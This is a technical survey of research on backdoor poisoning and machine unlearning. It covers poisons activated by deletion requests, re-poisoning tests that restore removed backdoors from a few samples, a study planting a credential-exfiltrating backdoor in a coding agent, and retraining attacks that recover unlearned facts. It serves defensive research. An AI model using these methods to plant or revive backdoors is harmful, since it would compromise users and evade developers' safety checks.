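An attacker can also design a poison to take effect only after a deletion. The attacker adds both poisoned samples and samples that mask the poison to the training set, so the trained model behaves normally and can pass a security check. Deleting the masking samples activates the poison. *ReVeil* (2025) notes that the attacker could be any legitimate user who contributes data and later asks for its removal.

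More thorough unlearning does not prevent this attack. Retraining without the masking samples leaves the poison in the training data with nothing to counteract it, so a method that perfectly imitates retraining reproduces the same harm.

*Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this with SISA, an exact method that trains separate models on separate parts of the data and retrains only those affected by a deletion. On CIFAR-10, deleting the masking samples raised the attack success rate from 9% to 89%. With two approximate methods, the rate rose from about 13% to about 87%.

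The approximate methods also lowered accuracy on clean images by 10 to 13 points. Zhao and colleagues found a similar loss when they deleted the same number of clean samples, which they take as evidence that general damage to the model did not cause the rise in attack success. The SISA result is stronger evidence, because accuracy fell by less than one point while the attack success rate rose by 80.

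*When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (2025) describes an attack in which the samples to be deleted have not been tampered with, so a provider that screened deletion requests for suspicious samples would find nothing wrong. The backdoor is still inactive after training, so the provider would have to check the model again after deletions.

Removing an active backdoor is also difficult. Zhao and colleagues tried pruning, a common defence that removes neurons with little activity on clean images. Pruning clearly lowered the attack success rate only after it had removed enough neurons to badly reduce the model's ordinary accuracy.

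Other malicious requests are meant to waste the provider's computing power. *Hard to Forget* (2021) showed that users can contribute data that makes later deletions slow, and compared this to a denial-of-service attack, which overloads a system until it stops being useful. *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (2024) explains that deleting such data pushes an approximate method's error above its permitted limit, so the provider has to retrain from scratch more often.

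The person who carries out the unlearning can also be the attacker. In *Forgetting to Forget*, Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025) planted a backdoor in a language model during the unlearning run. The model appeared to be unlearned until a question contained the trigger.

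## Restoring a removed backdoor with a few poisoned samples

A cleaned model may no longer respond to a backdoor's trigger but still learn the backdoor faster than a model that never had it. Researchers can check for this with a re-poisoning test, in which they train both models on the same few poisoned samples and compare their attack success rates.

Most of the direct evidence comes from backdoor removal methods, which assume that the developer knows less than in unlearning. The developer typically has a small set of clean images, but neither a picture of the trigger nor the list of poisoned samples that unlearning starts from.

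### One to ten poisoned images

The main evidence comes from Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*. They planted backdoors in image classifiers by poisoning 1%, 5% or 10% of the training data, with three image collections and three kinds of network. They used four attacks:

- BadNet puts a small checkerboard patch in the corner of an image.
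- Blended adds faint noise to the whole image.
- SSBA hides a different pattern in each image.
- LC alters only images that already belong to the attacker's chosen class, so every label stays correct.

They then cleaned the models with five existing methods. ANP, for example, prunes the neurons that seem most sensitive to small changes in their weights. FST fine-tunes the model on clean images to shift its internal features. BTI reconstructs the likely trigger and trains the model to ignore it.

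To re-poison a CIFAR-10 model, Min and colleagues trained it for five epochs on 1,000 images, of which one to ten were poisoned. Ten images are 0.4% of the 2,500 that an attacker would have used to poison 5% of the original data. The table gives attack success rates for ResNet-18 in this setting, averaged over three runs, with the number of poisoned images in brackets. PAM is Min and colleagues' method, described below.

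| Model | Before, average | BadNet (5) | Blended (1) | SSBA (10) | LC (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never poisoned | 0.7% | 0.2% | 8.1% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Cleaned with the true trigger | 1.3% | 1.1% | 4.9% | 2.5% | 0.4% |
| ANP | 1.5% | 100% | 54.9% | 82.7% | 97.9% |
| FST | 0.7% | 100% | 99.9% | 85.5% | 90.4% |
| BTI | 1.5% | 100% | 99.8% | 68.6% | 100% |
| PAM | 2.2% | 3.9% | 2.7% | 3.3% | 8.3% |

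Before re-poisoning, the FST models had about the same attack success as never-poisoned ones, but afterwards the two differed greatly. Across all settings, attack success returned to an average of about 82% for ANP and 85% for FST. There were exceptions. For example, when the attacker had originally poisoned only 1% of the data, ANP kept the Blended attack's success below 1% even after re-poisoning.

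Whether a never-poisoned model can learn a backdoor from this training depends on the number of samples, although Min and colleagues write that it cannot. They kept the numbers low partly because using ten BadNet images instead of five would significantly raise the attack success of a never-poisoned model. So the cleaned models fully relearned from five images a backdoor that a never-poisoned model starts to learn from ten. The gap may be wider, since the cleaned models might have needed only one or two images and the never-poisoned model might need fifty to reach 100% attack success. Testing every model with a range of sample counts would measure the gap.

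Another useful control would be a never-poisoned model that has gone through the same cleaning. Pruning or fine-tuning might make any network quicker to learn a new trigger, whether or not it had a backdoor before. Min and colleagues did not clean their never-poisoned models, so the comparison cannot separate this effect from a trace of the old backdoor. The effect would have to be very large to explain the results on its own, but it would be easy to check.

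### Why knowing the trigger helps

The models cleaned with the true trigger resisted re-poisoning about as well as never-poisoned ones. Min and colleagues call this method exact purification. The developer adds the attacker's trigger to 10% of the clean tuning images, keeps their correct labels, and fine-tunes the model for 20 epochs. The poisoned data had taught the model to associate the trigger with the attacker's label. Because the trigger now appears with every kind of label, the model stops making that association.

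This shows that a developer can make a model resistant without retraining it from scratch. It doesn't prove that no trace of the backdoor remains. Unlike a model that was never poisoned, this one was trained to ignore the trigger, and that training might offset a remaining trace.

The method also needs the trigger or something very close to it. BTI follows the same idea with a reconstructed trigger. Its models gave the attacker's answer on fewer than 3% of triggered images after cleaning, but on 69% to 100% after re-poisoning.

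Min and colleagues also restored the backdoor without changing the cleaned model. They trained a small network to alter each triggered image, by at most 16/255 of the colour range, so that the cleaned model would respond as its re-poisoned copy does. Their first version also worked on never-poisoned models, so they penalised alterations that worked on the model cleaned with the true trigger, which stood in for a never-poisoned one. The final version raised attack success by 66 points on average and had little effect on never-poisoned models. Because that difference is partly a result of the penalty, the re-poisoning test gives better evidence that the cleaned model retains a trace of the backdoor.

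### The path back to the backdoored model

Min and colleagues think that existing methods stop too close to the backdoored model. To test this, they mixed the weights of the two models. If W₀ is the backdoored model and W₁ the cleaned one, the mixtures are

W(t) = (1 − t) · W₀ + t · W₁

where t runs from 0 to 1. They measured attack success for models along this line. For models cleaned with existing methods, it had risen above 20% once the backdoored weights made up somewhat more than half of the mixture. For the model cleaned with the true trigger, it stayed low until they made up more than 80%.

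On this account, existing methods move the model only to the nearest weights that handle triggered images correctly, so a little training on poisoned samples is enough to undo the change. A developer who has the true trigger can move the model much further from its backdoored weights. But the evidence is only a correlation, and training on five poisoned images may not follow a straight line back to the backdoored weights.

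Path-Aware Minimization (PAM) tests the idea by pushing the model further on purpose. It starts from the backdoored model and uses clean images together with images that carry BTI's reconstructed trigger, all correctly labelled. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Start from the current weights W and move a distance ρ back towards the backdoored weights W₀, to the point W + ρ · (W₀ − W)/‖W₀ − W‖.
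2. Calculate the gradient of the loss at that point.
3. Use this gradient to update W itself.

The backdoor is stronger at the point in step 1, so triggered images usually produce a higher loss and a larger gradient there. Ordinary fine-tuning changes W little once W classifies images with the reconstructed trigger correctly, but PAM keeps updating W until models some way back along the path classify them correctly too.

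On CIFAR-10, PAM held average attack success after re-poisoning to between 1.9% and 5.0%, depending on the network and the amount of poison. BTI used the same reconstructed triggers but failed, so PAM's extra step seems to matter. The direction of that step seems to matter too. Min and colleagues combined BTI with sharpness-aware minimization, which calculates the gradient at a nearby point where the loss is higher but does not deliberately step toward the backdoored model. Attack success then returned to between 92% and 100%, although this combination had not fully removed the Blended backdoor before re-poisoning.

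This protection lowers accuracy on ordinary images. Min and colleagues put the drop at around two points, which is about right for CIFAR-10, but average accuracy fell more on CIFAR-100, from 78.8% to 75.6%, and on Tiny-ImageNet, from 73.1% to 68.2%. Protection was also weakest on Tiny-ImageNet, where average attack success after re-poisoning was 7.5%, compared with 1.4% for a never-poisoned model.

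A larger ρ gives more protection but usually lowers accuracy. Against the Blended attack on CIFAR-10, raising ρ from 0.1 to 0.9 reduced attack success after re-poisoning from 33% to 0.3%, and accuracy before re-poisoning from 94.0% to 92.0%. Min and colleagues used different values of ρ for different attacks, which a developer could not do without knowing the attack. They suggest choosing ρ so that accuracy stays above a set level, such as 92%.

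### Ten attacks instead of four

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, repeated the test with ten attacks on CIFAR-10 and found that PAM gave much weaker protection. They also proposed BI-BAU, which searches for altered images that still show their original content but get the attacker's label from the backdoored model, then trains the model to label them correctly. The table gives averages over the ten attacks for ResNet-18 re-poisoned with one to five images.

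| Method | Accuracy | Attack success after cleaning | After re-poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 90.3% | 97.0% | – |
| True trigger | 87.4% | 0.4% | 10.0% |
| ANP | 86.3% | 17.1% | 51.4% |
| SAU | 84.4% | 10.8% | 77.7% |
| PAM | 83.1% | 12.9% | 45.2% |
| BI-BAU | 84.2% | 3.9% | 12.5% |

Part of PAM's 45% comes from poison it never removed, since one of the attacks still succeeded on 55% of triggered images after cleaning. But PAM had reduced the BadNet attack's success rate to 0%, and five poisoned images raised it to 58%. Min and colleagues had measured 1.5% with the same attack, network, number of images and original share of poison. For ANP, Min and colleagues measured the higher rate, at 100% compared with 3.6% in Zhu and colleagues' test.

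The studies trained their original models differently, and may have trained the re-poisoned ones differently too. Zhu and colleagues give the clean part of the re-poisoning set as 0.02% of the training data, or ten images, whereas Min and colleagues used about 1,000. The 0.02% may be a misprint for 2%. A single re-poisoning test is not enough to rank cleaning methods.

Cleaning with the true trigger also protected models less reliably than before. It kept attack success below 3% for eight of the ten attacks, but ISSBA (which Min and colleagues call SSBA) returned to 26% and Refool to 71%. Refool uses reflections, like those in a window, as its trigger. Any model might learn such a natural-looking trigger from two images, or the cleaning may have left a trace. Zhu and colleagues state that clean models resist re-poisoning, but their detailed results for the ten attacks don't include a clean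 model, so it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

BI-BAU lowered accuracy by about six points on average. Zhu and colleagues also tested it against attacks designed to make the backdoor's features resemble those of ordinary images. BI-BAU still resisted re-poisoning, but accuracy fell by nearly 18 points.

They call backdoor unlearning "complete" when the cleaned model gives the same outputs as a clean model on both clean and poisoned inputs. Their theory treats the network as linear in its parameters. Two such networks with the same outputs would also respond identically to the same further training, so the definition would cover re-poisoning. But real networks change their internal features as they train, and two models with the same outputs may learn at very different speeds. In Min and colleagues' study, the FST models and the never-poisoned models had almost the same attack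 success until they were re-poisoned.

A tester might instead look for the trace inside the model. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (2024) proposes a "backdoor existence coefficient", which measures how closely backdoor-related neurons still behave as they did in the backdoored model. The coefficient stayed high after various defences, even though attack success was low.

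Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that the coefficient is a poor predictor of whether re-poisoning will restore a backdoor. Against BadNet, they report coefficients of 0.62 for ANP and 0.17 for SAU on a scale from 0 to 1, so ANP appears to have left far more of the backdoor in place. Yet after re-poisoning, the attack success rate was only 3.6% in the ANP model, compared with 97% in the SAU model. BI-BAU had nearly the same coefficient as SAU, at 0.15, but resisted re-poisoning almost completely.

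### Re-poisoning a vision-language model

In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) extended the test to LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that describes images and answers questions about them. They planted the backdoors by fine-tuning the model's adapter, which connects its image encoder to its language model. The training set had 3,000 examples, about 300 of them poisoned. Whenever an image contained the trigger, the model produced the phrase "you have been hacked lol".

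Their method, OrthoPurify, assumes that the developer has the adapter's weights from before the fine-tuning:

1. Subtract the old weights from the suspect ones to get the change ΔW, and find the ten directions in which each weight matrix changed most.
2. Fine-tune the old adapter briefly on 64 clean examples and find its ten main directions too.
3. Compare the two sets. Most directions nearly match, at angles below 30°, but a few are more than 70° away from anything in the clean set.
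4. Collect the directions with angles above 50° in a matrix D and remove them from the suspect weights W by calculating W − ΔW · D · Dᵀ.

The procedure took 46 seconds in one test. It reduced attack success to 0% in all 24 main tests, which covered two models, two tasks and six attacks. As a control, Yang and colleagues removed the same number of randomly chosen directions. The results varied widely, and the BadNet attack still succeeded 71% of the time on average, so it matters which directions the method removes.

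The cleaned models were then re-poisoned with 10 to 500 samples, using BadNet and TrojVLM, an attack designed for vision-language models. In models cleaned with older defences, as few as 50 samples, a sixth of the number used to plant the backdoor, restored high attack success. Attack success rose much more slowly in models cleaned with OrthoPurify.

Of the two older defences in this comparison, only Fine-Pruning provides much evidence about relearning. CLP, which prunes parts of the network with unusually large weights, had left attack success at 60% for BadNet and 51% for TrojVLM, so most of the backdoor remained before re-poisoning. Fine-Pruning, which prunes inactive neurons and then fine-tunes the rest, had reduced attack success to 0.6% and 3.7%, so the backdoor's rapid return after re-poisoning is more worrying in its case.

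Yang and colleagues conclude that OrthoPurify forces an attacker to rebuild the backdoor from scratch, but they didn't test this by re-poisoning an adapter that never had the backdoor. If such an adapter learned the backdoor as slowly as the OrthoPurify model, their conclusion would be right, but if it learned more slowly, some trace of the original backdoor would remain in the OrthoPurify model. They had already trained clean adapters for other parts of the study, so this control would have been easy to add.

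OrthoPurify may leave a trace of the backdoor. When Yang and colleagues kept only the part of the change along the directions that OrthoPurify removes, the backdoor mostly stopped working. They infer that the backdoor also relies on directions that the model uses for its ordinary task, which OrthoPurify leaves in place.

### How many samples a new backdoor needs

Large models don't necessarily need many poisoned samples to learn a new backdoor, though fifty may sound like very few for a model with seven billion parameters. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed in documents meant to teach them to produce gibberish after a trigger. At every size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not, although the largest models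 trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples barely changed the number of poisoned samples the attack needed. A re-poisoning test should therefore report the number of poisoned samples, because their share of the training set is a poor measure of how hard the attack was.

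The number of poisoned examples needed depends heavily on the behaviour. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, to carry out software tasks by running commands. Whenever the system date was in 2026, the backdoor made the model add a command that uploads the user's credentials. They counted the backdoor as installed if it worked on at least 90% of triggered requests. In 161 training runs, this never happened with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and it became common only from about 1,000.

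The 50 samples for a cleaned LLaVA can't be compared directly with the 250 or 750 for a fresh model, because the number needed also depends on the task and the samples. A never-poisoned CIFAR-10 classifier starts to learn BadNet from about ten images, so the number needed for a fresh backdoor varies by a factor of 75 or more between tasks. The samples also differ. Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents average 1,680 tokens (words or pieces of words), while a CIFAR-10 image is 32 pixels wide and Min and colleagues show it to the model five times. Souly and colleagues also found that an attack needs more poisoned samples when many of them share a training batch, perhaps because the model then makes fewer updates on poisoned data.

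Re-poisoning tests deliberately use numbers of poisoned samples close to the threshold at which a clean model starts to learn the backdoor, and chance has a large effect there. In one of Pallakonda and colleagues' settings, four runs that differed only in their random seed ended with almost identical training losses, yet their attack success ranged from 23% to 99.7%. A few runs per setting may therefore miss how much the results vary, and this variation could partly explain why the two CIFAR-10 studies disagree.

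### From backdoor removal to unlearning

Tests that re-poison models after applying unlearning algorithms proper are hard to find. *MUBox* applies such algorithms to a CIFAR-10 model trained with 5,000 poisoned images, but it measures attack success only directly after unlearning. Three of the algorithms, MSG, CT and NIU, repaired the effects of wrong labels but left the backdoor's attack success high. Re-poisoning these models would reveal little because the backdoor is still there, so the algorithms worth testing are those that bring attack success down. Min and colleagues leave unlearning in large models to future work.

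Some of the backdoor results probably also apply to unlearning, because gradient descent on the retain set closely resembles fine-tuning on clean images, and selective synaptic dampening (SSD) resembles pruning. Both methods put little pressure on the weights to move far from their old values once triggered inputs stop producing the attacker's answer.

It is harder to predict whether a few poisoned samples will restore the backdoor after unlearning with the forget set. Like exact purification, these methods have the real poisoned samples, but gradient ascent, for example, uses them to push the model away from the attacker's label without training it on the correct one. This may change the weights enough to keep the backdoor from returning quickly, or it may only suppress the attacker's label.

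If the forget set contains all the poison, the model retrained without it can serve as the never-poisoned control. A tester could poison the unlearned model and this control with 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 samples, repeat this with several random seeds, and compare how often the backdoor works at each sample count. A method with a strong (ε, δ) guarantee should produce similar results for both models, because the guarantee also covers further training.

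Re-poisoning can also happen by accident, without an attacker touching the model again. Suppose a developer has found most of the poison in CIFAR-10 but missed 100 poisoned images among the 50,000 used for training. After removing the backdoor, the developer repairs the model's accuracy by training it on 2,500 images from the retain set. On average, five of them will be poisoned, the same number that restored BadNet to 100% attack success in several of Min and colleagues' cleaned models.

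These results are weaker evidence about forget sets of ordinary data. A few samples can restore a backdoor for every input because the backdoor is a single rule. A thousand unrelated photographs or facts share no such rule, so training the model on five of them won't necessarily restore the rest.

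## Retraining on part of the forgotten data

If a developer makes a language model forget a hundred unrelated facts, retraining it on twenty of them should restore only those twenty. If many of the other eighty also return, the unlearning had not removed them from the model.

### Testing on facts left out of the retraining

In a held-out test, the tester splits the forgotten facts into two parts, retrains the unlearned model on one and asks it only about the other. The retraining data must not contain the held-out facts or allow anyone to work them out. A tester who measures relearn time, by contrast, uses the same examples for training and testing.

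Suppose there are 100 unrelated facts, with one four-option question about each. The original model answered 90 correctly, and after unlearning it answers 25 correctly, the same as guessing. The tester retrains the unlearned model on 20 of the facts and tests it on the other 80. The original model answered 72 of those 80 correctly, and guessing would get 20 right. If the retrained model gets 60 right, most of the 40 correct answers above the guessing score must come from information it retained through unlearning, because the retraining data contained nothing about those facts.

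Testing on all 100 facts would make it hard to tell recovered knowledge from new learning. A model that had kept none of the facts would learn the 20 used in retraining and guess 20 of the other 80 correctly, so its score would rise from 25 to 40 without any recovery.

The test still needs a model that never saw the facts as a control, because twenty questions can teach any model the format, or that the longest option is often the right one. Suppose this control gets 24 of the 80 right after the same retraining. The share of the lost knowledge that came back is then

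(unlearned − control) / (original − control) = (60 − 24) / (72 − 24) = 0.75

Retraining on twenty facts can restore others if unlearning taught the model something general, such as to answer wrongly whenever a certain subject comes up. In an extreme case, a model might learn to answer all of 100 true-or-false questions wrongly. Retraining it on twenty correct answers could teach it to swap its answers, and it would then get the other eighty right too. This counts as recovery because the model could only get every question wrong if its weights still contained the right answers.

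A low score after retraining is harder to interpret, because unlearning may have removed the facts or made the network difficult to train. The tester can check this by also asking about the 20 retraining facts. If the model failed to learn even those, its failure on the other 80 is weak evidence that unlearning removed them.

### Facts from pretraining and invented birthdays

Deeb and Roger (2024) used this design in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* They tested four sets of facts, chosen so that learning some would not help a model guess the rest. Three sets covered things the model had learned in pretraining, its initial training on general text: the years of events, questions from the general-knowledge exam MMLU, and questions from WMDP. The fourth set paired names with random birthdays, which Deeb and Roger first taught the model by fine-tuning.

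On the three pretraining sets, retraining brought accuracy on the held-out facts back to 88% of its level before unlearning, but that figure includes lucky guesses. If the original model had scored 80% on four-option questions, the retrained model would score about 70%, while a model that had lost everything would still score 25% by guessing. With that 25% as the control in the formula above, about 83% of the lost knowledge would have returned.

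No method tested came close to halving the accuracy on held-out facts, even when applied so strongly that it began to damage the model. Training the model on false versions of the facts also failed. For a developer who wants to remove hazardous knowledge, these results matter most, because such knowledge usually comes from pretraining.

The experiment on birthdays at first seemed to give the same result, but a reviewer noticed that some names appeared more than once with different birthdays. When Deeb and Roger removed the duplicates and repeated the experiment, retraining recovered nothing, which suggests that the unlearning had removed the birthdays from the weights. It is not obvious why the duplicates made such a difference, since learning one birthday for a name should make a model worse at giving another.

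The corrected result suggests that removal is possible under some conditions, but it is hard to tell which condition matters. Fine-tuning may change a model only superficially, so that unlearning can reverse the change, whereas many pretraining facts appear repeatedly and in different contexts. Another possibility is that random birthdays are easy to remove because each one is unrelated to the others. But the exact year of one event also reveals little about the year of another, and retraining still recovered the years about as readily as the answers to MMLU and WMDP. Mixing invented facts into the pretraining text of a new model and then trying to remove them would help distinguish between these explanations.

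Even fine-tuned facts can survive if unlearning changes layers other than the ones that learned them. Deeb and Roger also taught a model the birthdays by training one group of layers, then applied gradient ascent to other layers. This time, retraining on some birthdays brought back the rest. The layers that had learned the birthdays were unchanged, so the unlearning could only have masked the information in them.

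These results cast some doubt on tests such as TOFU, which also use fine-tuning to teach the model invented facts. An unlearning method that works on those facts may fail on facts learned in pretraining. But the evidence for this concern comes from a single set of birthdays, and a later study shows that unlearned TOFU facts can also be recovered.

### Two or three questions about celebrities

In *Erase or Hide?*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) retrained unlearned versions of the three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. They used TOFU and FaithUn, a set of 664 questions about 200 real celebrities, such as which country a person comes from. The model had learned the FaithUn facts in pretraining.

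The table gives scores on the part of the forget set that Yang and colleagues left out of the retraining. FaithUn scores are the percentage of three-option questions answered correctly, and TOFU scores measure how much of the right answer's wording the model produces. Gradient difference works like NegGrad+. DPO (direct preference optimization) trains the model to prefer a refusal to the right answer. SSIUU, Yang and colleagues' own method, aims to weaken the parts of the network that support an answer without strengthening the parts that oppose it.

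| Method | FaithUn, after 10% | FaithUn, after 30% | TOFU, before | TOFU, after 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 68.4 | 73.3 | 19.5 | 48.7 |
| Gradient difference | 48.1 | 54.8 | 19.3 | 45.4 |
| DPO | 31.6 | 46.7 | 19.6 | 87.4 |
| NPO | 18.3 | 18.8 | – | – |
| RMU | 52.6 | 75.5 | 14.0 | 88.0 |
| SSIUU | 14.8 | 14.3 | 17.8 | 31.8 |

Before unlearning, the model scored 92 on the FaithUn facts and 90 on the TOFU ones. Every unlearning method brought FaithUn accuracy down to 0%, but retraining on 10% of the forget set raised it to 68% in the model unlearned with gradient ascent. The forget set had only about 33 questions, so this retraining used two or three of them, which is unlikely to have taught the model the answers to the others.

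The starting point of 0% is misleading, though. Yang and colleagues stopped each method once accuracy had fallen to 33%, the level of guessing, and then dropped the questions that the model still got right, which brought the score to zero. If retraining only made the model guess again, it would get about a third of the remaining questions right. A fair baseline is therefore between 0% and 33%, depending on how many answers the retraining changes.

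Gradient ascent is well above that range. Its 68.4% is 13 correct answers out of 19, and a guesser would do that well only about once in 500 tries. RMU's 75.5% after retraining on 30% of the questions is also far too high for guessing. The 48.1% for gradient difference is weaker evidence, because with so few questions some of it could be luck. Yang and colleagues also report each model's highest score during retraining at three learning rates, which favours lucky results.

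SSIUU and NPO score below the level of guessing. This could mean the facts are gone, but a model that has kept its old wrong answers would score the same. A control model would help, but it would have to be a version of Llama that had never been trained on text about these celebrities, and nobody outside Meta could easily make one.

The results vary between models. After retraining on 30% of the questions, Qwen 2.5, which also has three billion parameters, reached 47.9% accuracy with NPO, compared with 18.8% for Llama. With SSIUU it reached 29.4%, about the level of guessing.

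*BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) reports that a Llama 3.2 of the same size that never trained on these authors scores about 41 on the same TOFU questions, because it can guess much of an answer's wording. Most of the rise in Yang and colleagues' scores, from below 20 to 49 for gradient ascent and 45 for gradient difference, therefore only brings the models back to the level of a model that never saw this data. SSIUU, at 32, is still below that level. The two studies trained their models separately, so small differences between these figures mean little.

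The scores for DPO and RMU, by contrast, are more than twice the retrained model's and almost equal to those before unlearning. All 40 forgotten questions in TOFU are about two authors, so the held-out test is not clean, because an answer about one book can reveal an author's genre. But four questions cannot contain the answers to the other 36. Facts learned by fine-tuning can therefore return almost completely, at least when unlearning is as light as it was here. Yang and colleagues used the lowest learning rate that brought the score down to the level of a randomly chosen wrong answer.

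### BLADE before and after retraining

BLADE, a method published in August 2026, did very well on the usual tests and still lost most of its advantage after retraining. It tries to make a model uncertain about the forgotten text. For each token, it lowers

max(0, 0.7 · log V − H)

where V is the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary and H is the entropy of its prediction, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over them. The largest possible entropy is log V. Once the entropy reaches 70% of this maximum, the expression is zero and the method stops working on that token. Before each step of forgetting, BLADE trains briefly on the retain set to repair any damage.

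Toufikuzzaman and colleagues combine the model's general usefulness, the probability it assigns to the forgotten answer and its output's overlap with that answer's wording into one score between 0 and 1. For removing 1% of TOFU from the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, BLADE scored 0.81 and its strongest rival, PDU, scored 0.69. After unlearning with BLADE, two prompts that pressed the model to answer extracted the forgotten answers less than 3% of the time.

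A model retrained without the forgotten authors' data scores only 0.66 on the same measure. The score rises as a model does worse on the forgotten questions, so a method that does worse on them than the retrained model can outscore it. The retrained model gives the right answers an average probability of 17%, and BLADE gives them 0.2%. BLADE also sometimes answers a forgotten question with meaningless strings of tokens, whereas a model never trained on the author would make a plausible guess.

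Toufikuzzaman and colleagues then trained the unlearned models on the forget set for one epoch. Averaged over two model sizes and three sizes of forget set, the score fell by 69% for BLADE, from about 0.82 to roughly 0.25, and by 61% for PDU, from about 0.78 to 0.30. BLADE scored higher than PDU before retraining but lower afterwards.

It is impossible to tell how much of this was recovery. The models were trained on the whole forget set and tested on the same questions, so even a model that had retained none of the answers would have learned some of them. TOFU's retrained model could have served as a control, but Toufikuzzaman and colleagues do not report giving it the same training. They also ran each test with only one random seed and one learning rate. Because the score includes general usefulness, damage from the extra training could explain part of the fall.

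Their explanation is that BLADE moves the model just far enough to hide the forgotten text, with no safety margin. This resembles Min and colleagues' account of why cleaned models quickly relearn a backdoor. BLADE's design is another reason for caution, because it leaves the original weights unchanged and puts every change into adapters, small sets of extra weights added to each layer. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues consider it an advantage that a developer can restore the original model by switching the adapters off, but anyone else who obtained the weights and adapters separately could do the same without any retraining.

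### Five images of a forgotten class

With images, a held-out test cannot meet the condition that the retraining data reveal nothing about the test data, because five photographs of aeroplanes contain a good deal of information about other aeroplanes. Only the control can therefore separate recovery from new learning.

Ha, Park and Yoon (2026), in *Unlearning's Blind Spots*, made ResNet-18 classifiers forget one class of CIFAR-10, or ten of the 100 classes in the similar CIFAR-100 collection. They first tried ordinary fine-tuning for one epoch on a few of the forgotten images. This mostly failed to restore the forgotten classes, and where it partly worked, it also badly damaged the rest of the model.

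Despite this evidence of forgetting, the networks still grouped the forgotten images together internally. A classifier turns an image into a list of features, and its last layer compares these features with a set of weights for each class. Unlearning can make the last layer stop choosing a class while leaving the features almost unchanged. To use this, Ha and colleagues averaged the features of five forgotten images to get a "prototype" of the class and mixed it into the last layer's weights for that class, changing nothing else in the network. They limited the mixing so that accuracy on the retained classes fell by at most one percentage point.

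The table shows the percentage of the forgotten classes' training images that each model labelled correctly after retraining. Before retraining, nearly all of the models had scored below 7%.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 58.7 | 44.6 |
| Boundary Expand | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| SalUn | 95.3 | 11.7 |
| DELETE | 83.8 | 31.7 |
| UNSC | 71.1 | 73.6 |
| Learn to Unlearn | 22.3 | 11.8 |
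| Spotter | 0.2 | 3.0 |

The retrained model had never seen an image of the forgotten CIFAR-10 class, but after training on five examples it recognised 59% of the class's images, because the features it had learned from the other nine classes also worked for this one. Therefore, only about 12 of UNSC's 71 percentage points are evidence that it retained information about the forgotten class.

Boundary Expand clearly kept information about the forgotten class. It moves the forgotten images into an extra, hidden class, so training does not push the network to change its features. SalUn and DELETE also kept a good deal of this information on CIFAR-10. SalUn's low figure on CIFAR-100 does not show successful forgetting, because the unlearned model classified only 23% of the retained training images correctly and was barely usable.

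Spotter, Ha and colleagues' own method, includes a loss term that pushes the features of forgotten images apart, so that their average no longer represents the class. This term is responsible for the resistance, since the prototype restored 99.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without it and less than 1% with it. But a model that cannot learn a class from five images is further from the retrained model than the UNSC model is.

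Ha and colleagues accept this because their goal is to stop someone from quickly restoring a removed class or a removed person's identity, not to match the retrained model. This is a sensible aim for a face-recognition system, and retraining without the person's photographs would not achieve it. The protection is clearly limited, though, because someone with five photographs of a person could compute a prototype with a different, unmodified network.

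### Image generators compared with a retrained model

Mandal and Gottwald (2025), in *UNO*, gave a retrained model the same brief training as their unlearned ones. The models were variational autoencoders, small networks that turn random numbers into images. One was trained on handwritten digits from MNIST and had to forget the digit 1. The other was trained on celebrity photographs from CelebA and had to forget male faces.

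Their method, also called UNO, continues training on the retain set and adds a penalty proportional to cos²θ, where θ is the angle between the gradients for the retain set and the forget set. The penalty is zero when the gradients are at right angles. A small step that improves the model's performance on the retained images then has almost no effect on its performance on the forgotten ones.

Mandal and Gottwald trained each unlearned model on 20 forgotten images for 50 steps and measured how much the share of forgotten images in its output changed. They divided this change by the change in a model trained only on the retain set. A ratio of 1 means the two changes were equal.

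| Method | MNIST | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | – |
| Gradient surgery | 0.29 | 1.33 |
| UNO | 0.27 | 1.36 |
| UNO-S | 0.29 | 1.53 |

Gradient surgery removes from each training step the part that lies along the forget set's gradient, and UNO-S alternates it with UNO. On MNIST, the models unlearned by each method regained the digit more slowly than the retrained model learned it. Mandal and Gottwald take this as a sign of successful unlearning. It is evidence against a hidden memory of the digit, but a ratio of 0.27 is also far from 1, so the unlearning probably left some obstacle to learning, as with SCRUB's long relearn time. A low ratio alone is weak evidence of successful unlearning, since gradient ascent scored zero but also ruined the generator, whose images were no longer recognisable as digits.

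On CelebA, every method regained male faces faster than the retrained model learned them. This suggests that the networks still held something about those faces, but the evidence is limited because Mandal and Gottwald ran each test once and counted faces in only 128 generated images. If 30% of the retrained model's images showed male faces after the training and 41% of UNO's did, the difference could still be due to chance. The agreement between the methods adds limited support, because every ratio has the retrained model's result as its denominator. If that model happened to produce few male faces in its one run, every ratio would be too high.

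Mandal and Gottwald did not run the comparison on their largest generator, which makes images from the ImageNet collection, because training a control from scratch would have taken too much computing power.

### Learning rate and training budget

All these results depend on how the tester retrains the model. The learning rate sets the size of each training step. Any unlearning method looks robust if the rate is too low, because the model hardly changes, or too high, because the training damages the network, including whatever knowledge it had kept. Recovery appears only at rates in between, and the best rate differs from model to model.

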